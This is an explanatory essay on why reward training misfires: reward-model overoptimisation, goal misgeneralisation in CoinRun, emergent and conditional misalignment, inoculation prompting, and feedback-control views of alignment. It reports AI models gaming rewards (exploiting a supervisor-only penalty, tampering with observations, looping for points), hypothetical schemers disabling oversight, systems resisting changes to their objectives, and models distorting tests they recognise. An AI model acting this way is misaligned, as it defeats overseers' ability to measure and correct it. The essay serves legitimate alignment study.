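As a more obvious fix, Baldo and colleagues also built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the faults Dynalize had found and added them to the roughly 30,000 on which they had trained the reward model. The new reward model was hacked again, mostly in different ways, although its accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. Correcting the known errors left others that could be exploited during training, and the usual accuracy test did not reveal them.

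Dynalize has the same weakness in a milder form. It can penalise a pattern only after the pattern has appeared in several responses, and only if the language model that checks them flags it as a fault. Its benchmark scores also fell from their peak, though by much less.

### Pessimistic scores

If a reward model is least reliable on unusual responses, developers can mark such responses down before anyone has identified a particular fault. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n:

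pessimistic score = reward model's score − λ × estimated uncertainty

One way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train a small network to predict the model's internal values on typical responses. The network's predictions should be good for similar responses and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the squared prediction error serves as the uncertainty estimate. A pessimistic score is the reward minus λ times this uncertainty. If λ is 0.5, a response with a reward of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2 gets a pessimistic score of 1.9, while one with a reward of 2.6 and an uncertainty of 2 gets 1.6, so the more familiar response ranks higher.

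Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-weight model on questions with known answers, choosing among up to 512 responses. They trained the uncertainty estimate only on the school mathematics of GSM8K. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with pessimism | Pessimism alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
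| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Pessimism greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the best choice was to ignore the reward model and take the most typical response, which suggests that the reward model measured quality poorly there to begin with. Pessimism limits the damage from a poor reward model but can't add the information about quality that the model lacks.

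The proof for the method covers only a simplified linear case, and the experiments do not update a policy's weights. A policy trained against the pessimistic score could also learn to exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate, because that estimate comes from another fixed network.

### Checkable answers

For some tasks, developers can replace the learned reward model with a rule. Yang, Jiang and colleagues list rules that compare a mathematical answer with the known one, run a program's unit tests, and check that a response has the required format. Baldo and colleagues note that training can continue much longer with such rewards than with preference models, which fits the idea that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors in the measurement.

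A rule still measures only what it checks. If three unit tests each check a sorting program on one particular list, a program that just stores the three sorted lists will pass. The results are correct for those lists but don't show whether the program can sort any others.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied programmed rewards in small grid worlds presented to language models as text. Each world has an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In one world, the observed reward deducts points for crossing a hazardous area only when a supervisor is present, whereas the hidden score always deducts them. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini took the hazardous shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, averaging 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. In a tomato-watering game where an agent can change what it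 observes instead of watering the plants, the same model averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden score.

In a boat-race world, the agent earns rewards for stepping onto arrow tiles, which the designers placed to lead it around a circuit. In one run, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward repeatedly. The prompts did not mention the purpose of the game, so some failures could be misunderstandings. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A related model with more extended reasoning scored 48 without that instruction.

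Those models had no training on the games. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the observed rewards, the gap to the hidden score widened. The models were competent enough to find a high-reward strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering the safer one. Finer credit assignment and encouragement to explore did not solve this. The rewards contained no noise, so the problem came entirely from what they omitted.

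Hidden scores can also be misleading. One model scored well in a world that tests whether an agent resists shutdown, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

### A controller and its sensor

The claim that a controller is only as good as its sensor combines several steps:

1. A feedback controller responds to a measurement, not directly to the quantity that its designers care about.
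2. A controller that works well therefore brings the measurement to its target, and any error in the measurement remains in the result.
3. In reward training, the reward is the loop's only measurement of the intended objective.
4. The reward overrates some responses.
5. Training makes highly rewarded responses more likely, including overrated ones.
6. More effective control of the reward therefore does not ensure the intended behaviour, and beyond some point makes the behaviour worse.

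The general statements about feedback are standard control theory, and the miscalibrated thermometer illustrates them. The experiments with gold models and benchmarks give strong evidence that some responses get higher rewards than they deserve and that training steers models toward those responses.

A KL penalty supplements the reward by keeping the policy near a reference model that has already learned a good deal about sensible answers from demonstrations. In the three-answer example, the penalty kept the overrated answer rare at β = 0.2. However, it discourages departures from the reference model whether they make answers better or worse, so it limits change without providing a second measure of quality.

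A flawed reward can still improve a policy substantially, since every overoptimisation curve begins with a rise. But developers cannot rely on a better optimiser, a steadier loop or more training steps to make up for the reward's flaws.

### Perrier's reply

Perrier considers Goodhart's law as an objection to his case for formal control theory. He replies that the law applies to any method based on optimisation, and that control theory has tools for handling uncertain models or adversarial conditions. His examples include minimax optimisation (choosing the option with the best worst case), robust model predictive control (planning ahead while allowing for disturbances), and game theory.

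These tools can handle some sensor errors. If a thermometer can be wrong by at most 1 degree and the room must never fall below 20, the controller can aim for a reading of 21. The same reasoning applies to rewards. Suppose one response scores 1.0 with an error of at most 0.2, and another scores 1.5 with an error of at most 0.8. Their worst cases are 0.8 and 0.7, so a minimax rule selects the first response. Pessimistic scoring uses this principle, and its results on GSM8K support Perrier's view that control theory can help.

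But robust control needs a limit on the error, and a reward model doesn't come with one. Its error also depends on what the policy does. Gao and colleagues observed that proxy scores eventually grow roughly in proportion to d. Suppose the proxy score is 1.2 × d and the true reward follows the earlier best-of-n curve, d × (1 − 0.25 × d). The reward model then overrates the policy by 0.45 at d = 1 and by 4.8 at d = 4. A limit developers measured near the reference model, at d = 1, would be more than ten times too small at d = 4.

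Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) show in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* how large a reward model's errors can become when someone searches for them. They trained a model to find meaningless text that the reward model would score highly. In their two experiments, the gibberish averaged 33.6 and 43.8, while answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.5. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so unfamiliar text did not score well in general. The search had no KL penalty and deliberately went beyond natural language, which an ordinary training run would be unlikely to do. Still, the reward model ranked first on a public benchmark, so a high ranking does not rule out errors this large.

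Developers could try to bound the error by keeping the policy close to the reference model, where people have checked the scores. This is probably the best version of Perrier's reply, but a KL limit constrains an average, not the worst response. If the reference model gives a particular response one time in a billion, raising that response's probability to 1% produces a KL divergence of only 0.01 × ln(10,000,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99), or about 0.15 nats. A policy well inside a limit of 6 nats could therefore give one in a hundred users a response that the reference model almost never produces and no annotator has seen.

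A game-theoretic treatment meets a similar difficulty, because the designer has to describe the opponent's possible moves, which here include every way of earning an undeserved score. In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, the retrained reward model was exploited in ways that had not been listed. To bound the error reliably, developers need accurate judgements of the current policy's responses. Robust control can make good use of these judgements but cannot produce them.

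## Correct feedback and unintended generalisation

If a reward scored every training response exactly as developers wished, a stable training loop would produce the behaviour they want on the training cases. But those cases are only a sample of the situations a system will meet, and several internal rules can fit the same feedback on every training case and differ elsewhere. The two-weight refusal model was an example of this. The standard demonstration in a trained agent comes from a video game.

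### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

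This reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and it earned the reward only by doing so. The agent learned to get the coin reliably. When Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where the system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would have failed in a different and usually less worrying way, because incompetence limits what a system can do. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, also distinguish it from reward hacking, which is visible in the training situations, whereas goal misgeneralisation shows only when the situations change.

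Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that used no input from the screen and cycled through three rightward moves got the coin 55.50% of the time, by running into it. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin in view behind it.

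Armstrong and colleagues presented their own remedy, a proprietary method that outsiders can't easily check. Their agent explored 50 test levels without reward, and the method produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them, adding a single bit of information that 200 million steps of correct reward had not supplied. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time.

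In the training levels, going right and going to the coin require the same actions, so both rules earn the same average reward. Even a few different levels change that. Suppose that 2% of the levels have the coin in a random place and that a policy of going right gets it in 55% of those. Its average reward is then 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91, compared with 10 for a policy that always gets the coin. The difference is under 1%, but the policy that always gets the coin has the higher average throughout training. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising 2% of the levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test levels, and that more randomisation helped further. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

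### Which rule the agent learns

The agent might have learned to go to the wall where the coin used to be, rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. PPO's critic, however, gave its highest estimates of future reward just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The policy and the critic therefore learned different wrong rules from the same training run with a correct reward, even though the two networks share many of their layers.

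In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It picked the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. This was not a mistake under the reward, because the designers had never specified whether they meant the colour or the shape.

In another maze task, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

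Langosco and colleagues expect learned substitutes to be easier to learn than the intended objective, because the agent may be able to recognise them from simpler features or may encounter them more often during training, as it does with keys. But nobody can yet predict from a set of training cases which rule the agent will learn. It is also hard to predict how much variety the training needs. In CoinRun, varying two per cent of the training levels helped a great deal, but an agent trained to find cheese in a maze kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

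### Zero error and observability

Training can reach zero error on every training case, with every case scored correctly, and still leave the system's later behaviour undetermined. Developers want the system to behave well in cases that training didn't include, and training has stopped by the time those cases arrive. A thermostat with an accurate thermometer, by contrast, has succeeded when the measured error is zero, because it only has to control the temperature where the thermometer is, and it will measure again a minute later.

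Control theory does have a way to describe what measurements leave open. A system is *observable* if its outputs over some finite time, together with its known inputs, are enough to work out its internal state. Take a house with a thermometer in the living room and none in the bedroom. Let L and B be the two temperatures, and suppose that for the moment heat moves only between the rooms:

next L = L + 0.1 × (B − L)

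If the living room cools from 20 degrees to 19.5, the bedroom must be at 15. Two readings in one room are enough to determine the temperature of both, so the house is observable. If the rooms were perfectly insulated from each other, the living-room readings would depend only on the living room's temperature, and a thermostat could hold that room at exactly 20 while the pipes in the bedroom froze.

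A trained network is more like the insulated house. Repeating the refusal model's training requests could not distinguish its two weights, nor could more ordinary CoinRun levels distinguish the agent's possible rules. Distinguishing them took a different kind of case, the frozen program for the weights and a misplaced coin for the rules.

Engineers can tolerate an unobservable quantity if it settles without intervention, and they call such a system *detectable*. Weight decay has roughly this effect on the refusal model. The training data never correct the difference between the two weights, but weight decay shrinks it, so training ends near (0.5, 0.5) from any starting point. The result is predictable, but it isn't the intended rule (1, 0), because weight decay favours small weights regardless of which rule they implement.

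The comparison has limits, because developers can read every weight directly. But they don't have a list of the prompts that would distinguish the possible rules.

Langosco and colleagues connect their results to a related problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program tries to infer the reward behind the behaviour it observes. Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Ambiguity is harmful when two possible rewards lead to the same best behaviour in every situation seen so far but to different behaviour in others. Observing more of the same situations doesn't resolve it.

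### What reward does to a policy

The coin agent earned a lot of reward in training, then ran past the coin, its only source of reward. This conflicts with the common expectation that a capable system trained on reward will seek reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that this expectation rests on a misunderstanding of how reward works in policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

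Reward affects a policy only through updates. It determines the advantage, which scales a change in the weights. In the usual set-up, the network never receives its reward as an input, and there are no more rewards once training ends.

The next premise is that an update makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and in doing so strengthens computations that lead to those actions. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever in the network recognises rubbish and moves the arm toward it. He originally made the stronger claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he withdrew that as a general claim. One way it can fail is that an update can start a new computation as well as strengthen an old one. In the small network used earlier to explain backpropagation,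 one weight was 0 and so contributed nothing to the output, but its gradient was 0.090, so an update would still change it.

The effect of training also depends on which computations produced the rewarded actions. If the robot earned its rewards through computations about rubbish, training strengthens those computations. It would also strengthen computations about the button only if they had already been helping to earn reward.

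Turner concludes that a system trained on reward need not pursue reward, where pursuing reward means reliably choosing reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. A robot that has learned to clear rubbish has no special reason to press its own reward button. If it can foresee that pressing the button would retrain it to press buttons, it has a reason not to, because it would then clear less rubbish.

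These premises imply that such systems need not come to value reward above everything else. The essay makes the stronger prediction that they *will not*, which also requires assuming that computations about reward contribute little to the systems' behaviour during training. This assumption is plausible for a robot that starts out knowing nothing, but less so for a language model, which has seen a great deal of text about rewards and graders before its reward training begins. Turner wrote at the time that he had not yet tried to analyse the language model case.

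*Two notions of a goal* separates target states from success metrics, which helps with the comparison to control. A thermostat's set-point is a target state that the thermostat uses every time it acts. A reward is a success metric that shapes the policy from outside, and the policy may end up with a quite different target state, such as the right-hand end of the level, or with none.

### Selection and planning

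Turner responds to the objection that training selects for high reward and so should favour systems that pursue reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. He adds that evolution selected for having descendants and produced people who care about many other things.

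The reply works as long as systems are rewarded exactly when they do the task correctly, which isn't the case when the reward is flawed. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 training tasks have a faulty grader that rejects correct work and accepts something else. A system that aims to do the tasks correctly is rewarded on at most 990 of them, while one that aims for reward could be rewarded on all 1,000, so selection favours the second system over the first. But selection doesn't favour the reward-seeking system over one that does the ordinary tasks properly and has learned a separate bad habit for each of the ten faulty ones, because that system is also rewarded on all 1,000.

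A second objection comes from algorithms that plan by learning to predict reward and choosing the action with the best prediction. *Value iteration*, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and passes values backward from each state to the ones that lead to it. If a state is worth 10 and values shrink by 10% per step, the state before it is worth 9 and the one before that 8.1. An agent that follows the table will take many steps to reach a large reward, and it seems fair to call reward its target. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks this is true of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

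Turner accepts the mathematics but doubts that it applies. The guarantee requires the algorithm to work through every state, and no robot can try every action in the real world and survive. This answers the claim that reward *must* become the target, but neither this objection nor his argument from policy gradients shows that planning systems won't target reward in practice.

The *behavioral selection model*, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in 2025, turns the selection objection into a method. A follow-up by one of its authors, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, sets out the question to ask: which patterns of thought lead to actions in training that cause those same patterns to survive into use? It names several answers:

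- *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, or something close to it such as surviving training, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* behave in whatever way training favours because they want influence later, for some other long-term purpose.
- *Kludges* pursue a collection of narrower aims that happened to pay off in training, such as flattering the user.

The CoinRun ambiguity arises here too, with much more at stake. If one way of behaving earns the most reward in training, the best-adapted version of each kind of system will behave that way. They would behave differently in use, where a schemer might disable oversight and a kludge probably couldn't carry out any strategy far outside its experience.

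The model identifies which motives would fit a training process, but not how likely each one is. The follow-up also acknowledges that it leaves out a system's own reflection on its aims, which might be the main influence on them, and that motives may keep changing after release. Still, the model shows how little a record of good or bad rewards can reveal about motives. An observer who sees a system exploit a faulty grader can't tell from that alone which of these systems it is. Good behaviour can mislead too, as when the model in Çağatan and Zhao's shutdown test mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

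### From insecure code to general malice

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour in unrelated contexts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on demonstrations in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The training data contained no examples of this behaviour, which Betley and colleagues named *emergent misalignment*.

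These demonstrations were deliberately bad, so the experiment isn't an example of correct feedback generalising in an unintended way. But it has the same ambiguity, because the demonstrations fit both "write insecure code when asked for code" and "harm people when you can". Fine-tuning moved the models part of the way toward the broader rule. An update on one prompt affects responses to others because the same weights produce them all, but researchers had no way to tell beforehand that fine-tuning on insecure code would affect medical advice.

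Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code for the same requests showed no broad misalignment. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The two insecure-code datasets differed only in the user's requests.

Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching version gives no reason to assume a malicious assistant. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a similar explanation, in which fine-tuning shifts a model away from its usual helpful character because the examples look more like the work of a malicious one. One of their own results fits this explanation less well. Training a model to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced some emergent misalignment,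 while training on popular tastes did not. Unpopular tastes aren't malicious, but Tan and colleagues propose that the model treats them as a sign of ill intent anyway, which may be right but is hard to check.

### Changing the prompt

If the request affects what a model learns from a response, developers can change the request to influence what the model learns. Tan and colleagues add an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the unwanted trait, train on unchanged responses, and leave the instruction out when the model is used. They call this *inoculation prompting*.

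In their simplest test, they rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learned to use both, even on unrelated prompts. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered unrelated prompts in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

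The gradient of cross-entropy suggests why a model learns a trait less strongly when the training prompt asks for it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering an English question in Spanish, and is trained on an answer in Spanish and in capital letters. The error on the choice of Spanish is 0.99, which pushes the model strongly toward Spanish. If the prompt asks for Spanish, the chance may already be 95%, so the error is 0.05 and the push is about a twentieth as strong. The capital letters are just as unexpected as before, so the push toward them stays the same. Tan and colleagues explain the effect this way, saying that a less surprising trait puts less pressure on the model to change in general. However, asking for Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in a smaller model.

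They tested the explanation in several ways. With the insecure code, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, and so did a prompt describing an assistant whose code often has subtle errors. A prompt worded almost the same as the second, but without the mention of errors, had no such effect. In another test, they first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. A prompt's effect therefore depends on whether it brings out the trait in the model being trained.

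A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), measured this with milder traits, such as being playful or brief. How much a prompt raised a trait before training was roughly proportional to how much the same prompt, used during training, lowered that trait afterwards.

These results all come from fine-tuning on demonstrations. There is less evidence on reward training, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning.

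The target outputs did not change between these runs, which complicates the comparison with control. An engineer can explain what a thermostat is doing from its set-point and readings, but knowing every target response used in training isn't enough to tell what a model learned from them. That also requires knowing the prompts and how the model would have answered them before training.

### How the goblins spread

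Behaviour learned under one prompt can also appear under others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI later found that responses using the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, these responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

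The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was partly responsible for the model's habit of using "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers containing either word above other answers to the same problem, which is an ordinary flaw in a reward. But the reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, and during training the words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. A habit can spread this way and still appear mostly where it began. For example, if mentions double from 100 to 200 with the prompt and from 1 to 2 without it, almost all of them still occur with the prompt.

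The goblin mentions spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, although inoculation might have been expected to prevent this because the prompt asked for playful language. One possible explanation is that the prompt asked for playfulness but not for goblins. Goblins were still surprising under it, so training still pushed the model toward them in general. This would fit the failure of Tan and colleagues' almost identical prompt, but nobody has tested it here. The mentions also spread through later fine-tuning data, which included responses from reward training. OpenAI found many examples in that data that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

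### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Adding varied levels corrected the coin agent's behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether good examples can also correct a language model trained on bad ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and counted misaligned answers. They repeated the questions with an instruction to answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look a little like the coding data.

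| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned, plain question | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

These models rarely give misaligned answers to the plain questions, even when 90% of their training data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues call the misalignment that remains *conditional misalignment*. Training on the good examples after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the questions in Python format and to almost none of the plain ones.

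Inoculated models had the same weakness. After training with the "malicious, evil" prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not have this effect on the original model. In another experiment, training on a small set of innocuous biographical answers had led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a question came in a particular format. Inoculation with a prompt about role-playing brought this close to zero in most runs, but the rate was nearly 100% when the researchers put the same prompt back. A prompt with the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also brought the persona back in some runs, so the model still had the trait and prompts other than the training prompt could trigger it.

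Even the teaching version of the insecure code, which had seemed harmless in 2025, led GPT-4.1 models trained on it to give misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o models trained on it almost never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

Inoculation can leave a model with less misalignment when the training responses come from the model itself, as they do in reward training. In a test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time under the exact training prompt, compared with about 22% after training on another model's responses. Under similar or opposite prompts, the version trained on its own responses gave no misaligned answers. Training on its own responses hardly helped Qwen3-32B.

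A model with two weights shows how good examples can have this result:

misbehaviour score = w1 × (1 if the prompt resembles the coding data, otherwise 0) + w2

The bad examples all resemble the coding data and have a target of 1, so they require only that w1 + w2 = 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5), and the model misbehaves to some degree everywhere, which is emergent misalignment. Adding ordinary conversations with a target of 0 also requires w2 = 0, so training ends at (1, 0). The score on ordinary prompts then falls from 0.5 to 0, while prompts that resemble the coding data still score 1.

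Real models are less tidy than the example, and in the experiments good data usually reduced misbehaviour under the cue as well. But the example shows how adding such data differs from randomising the coins. A level with a misplaced coin looked like any other level, but the two rules earned different rewards on it. Ordinary conversations are so unlike the coding data that a model can fit both sets by behaving differently in each. To separate the rules, developers would need good answers to prompts that carry the cue, which they can't write without knowing what the cue is.

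## Testing and retraining as a feedback loop

Developers usually test a trained model, look for behaviour they don't want, change the data or the rewards, and train again. This *retraining loop* can correct mistakes that the original training signal would never reveal. If testers move the coin and the agent runs past it, the developers can add levels with the coin in different places to the training data. In the heated room analogy, the model is the plant, the tests are the sensor, and another round of training is the actuator.

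OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update was one iteration of such a loop. Some researchers think a similar loop could keep far more capable systems working as intended, including systems that help build their own successors. Critics doubt that developers would know what to measure or how to adjust the systems in response.

### Correction along the way

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made an early version of the case for feedback using a self-driving car. To drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors, the car would have to plan for the weather, road friction and the movements of every other vehicle before setting off. Small errors would add up. A heading wrong by 0.1 degrees puts a car 5 centimetres off course after 30 metres, which a driver corrects without noticing, but 175 metres off after 100 kilometres if nothing corrects it.

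Theorems in control theory support this. For many motion tasks, engineers can build a feedback controller that is guaranteed to steer a vehicle safely to its goal even if an adversary pushes it, as long as the strength of the pushes is limited. If the vehicle instead follows a plan that doesn't use sensors, some push can usually make it fail.

Shah compared the car without sensors to a proposal called *ambitious value learning*, in which an AI system learns a complete description of what people value and then acts on it indefinitely. The description would have to cover technologies and situations that nobody has thought of, and people's preferences will change as those arrive. He concluded that any plan for aligning AI needs some way to take in new information about what people want in very different circumstances, though it doesn't have to question them every few minutes.

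Shah also described two difficulties. A system that always maximises its current estimate of what people want has an incentive to prevent that estimate from changing. Suppose it scores plan A at 10 and plan B at 6, and predicts that people's next answers will make it choose B. By its current estimate, ignoring those answers leads to a plan that scores 4 points higher. People may also be unable to judge the questions that a very capable system raises. This worried Shah less, because by then people would probably have settled the easier questions, and other AI tools could help with the hard ones.

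His last difficulty is that the comparison is inexact, because the car's passengers know they want to go to Los Angeles, but people don't fully know what they want from AI. The loop therefore has to manage how people find out what they want, as well as how the system learns it from them.

### Millidge's argument

*Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (Millidge, 2025) applies feedback control to *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which an AI system improves itself or trains its successor, and the improved system then does the same. Millidge is mainly concerned with changes in the plant, since each round of improvement may alter the system's values, whereas Shah considers a set-point that moves as people's preferences change.

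His illustration is a world whose engineers have never thought of feedback. They try to reach Mars by pointing a rocket in exactly the right direction and letting it coast. Turbulence during the launch shifts the angle slightly, and the rocket misses by millions of kilometres. Physicists in that world might then prove that nobody can ever reach another planet. Their proof would be correct for rockets that can't steer. Millidge thinks that much pessimism about AI has the same flaw, because it assumes that developers must load exactly the right values into a system before it starts to improve itself. The argument has these steps:

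1. Self-improvement will disturb a system's values in ways that nobody can predict in detail, so a precise start would not be enough.
2. Feedback makes a precise start unnecessary, because a controller removes deviations as they appear.
3. The controller needs only a rough model of the system, and can be much simpler than the system.
4. Tests and *interpretability*, the study of what a network's internal values represent, can serve as sensors.
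5. Fine-tuning and other ways of editing a model can serve as actuators.
6. The loop can run at least as fast as the values drift, if necessary because the developers pause the system between rounds.

Millidge concludes that if anyone keeps a self-improving system aligned, it will be through some kind of feedback. This claim is weaker than saying that feedback will work, and even critics of the essay accept much of it. One commenter called feedback control probably necessary and added that nobody has a good plan for it yet.

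### An imperfect start and an unknown plant

A small calculation shows why feedback makes the starting point less important. Suppose that a single number measures how far a model is from the intended objective, that this error grows by 10% in each round of development, and that retraining removes half of the error measured at the start of the round:

next error = 1.1 × error − 0.5 × measured error

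If the measurement is accurate and current, each round shrinks the error to 60% of its previous size. Developers who start with five times the error need only about three more rounds to reach the same level. Without correction, the error would double in a little over seven rounds, whatever its starting size.

Testing and retraining can't fix a model that starts out too badly aligned. Millidge compares this to a rocket that launches pointing at the ground and crashes before its thrusters can correct its course. He thinks some current models, such as Anthropic's Claude, may already be aligned well enough to start from.

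A commenter on Millidge's essay objected that it misreads the pessimists. According to the commenter, they claim that the first system will already have the wrong goals, not that a small initial error will grow. They expect the system to accept correction only because it isn't yet capable enough for those goals to give it a reason to resist. Feedback can correct a large initial error only if the sensor detects it. In the example, this system would have a large true error but a measured error of zero, so the loop, which corrects half the measured error, would do nothing while the true error grew.

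The third step, that a rough model of the plant is enough, has good support in engineering. A simple PID controller can balance a pole on a moving cart, and a thermostat needs no equations for how air circulates in a room. Millidge adds that control helps make its own assumptions true, because a controller relies on simple approximations that are accurate near the set-point and keeps the system close to it. He reasons "almost by induction" that a system that starts in a sensible place can stay in one.

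The induction requires every round to be small. Several commenters doubted this, arguing that nobody knows the physics of self-improvement as engineers know the physics of rockets. One pointed out that self-improvement makes changes of finite size, that even a small change might have large effects, and that a system may behave differently once its capabilities pass some threshold. In the example, removing half the error each round is enough if growth stays below 50% a round. If a new capability raised the growth to 70%, the error would increase by 20% a round even with perfect, immediate measurements. The developers could strengthen the corrections, but only if they noticed the change in time. Robust control, which Perrier recommends, would need a known limit on such changes.

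### What the tests measure

Developers have a complete copy of a model's weights and can record every value it computes. Millidge therefore calls observability "theoretically almost total", but acknowledges that using all this information would probably take major advances in interpretability.

The size of those advances is in dispute. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, suggests that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left in thin air could probably explain it quickly. Kaj Sotala, replying to Byrnes, expected a rigorous theory for such questions in less than a decade, unless developers keep switching to designs that work differently. Until there is such a theory, the sensor consists mainly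 of behavioural tests, and each test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Dubiński and colleagues' models, which gave misaligned answers mostly when a question resembled their coding data, would have passed a test of plain questions. A model that recognises when it is being trained or tested can also distort the measurements.

Another commenter on Millidge's essay made a more basic objection. Control theory is for systems that a controller can move only through a limited actuator, such as a heater or a rudder, whereas developers can change every weight in a model directly. They lack a precise set-point and a reliable way to tell how far the model is from it. If they could measure that distance, the commenter argued, they could follow its gradient and wouldn't need control theory. An imperfect measurement would still be open to Goodhart's law, and feedback would not help with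 that.

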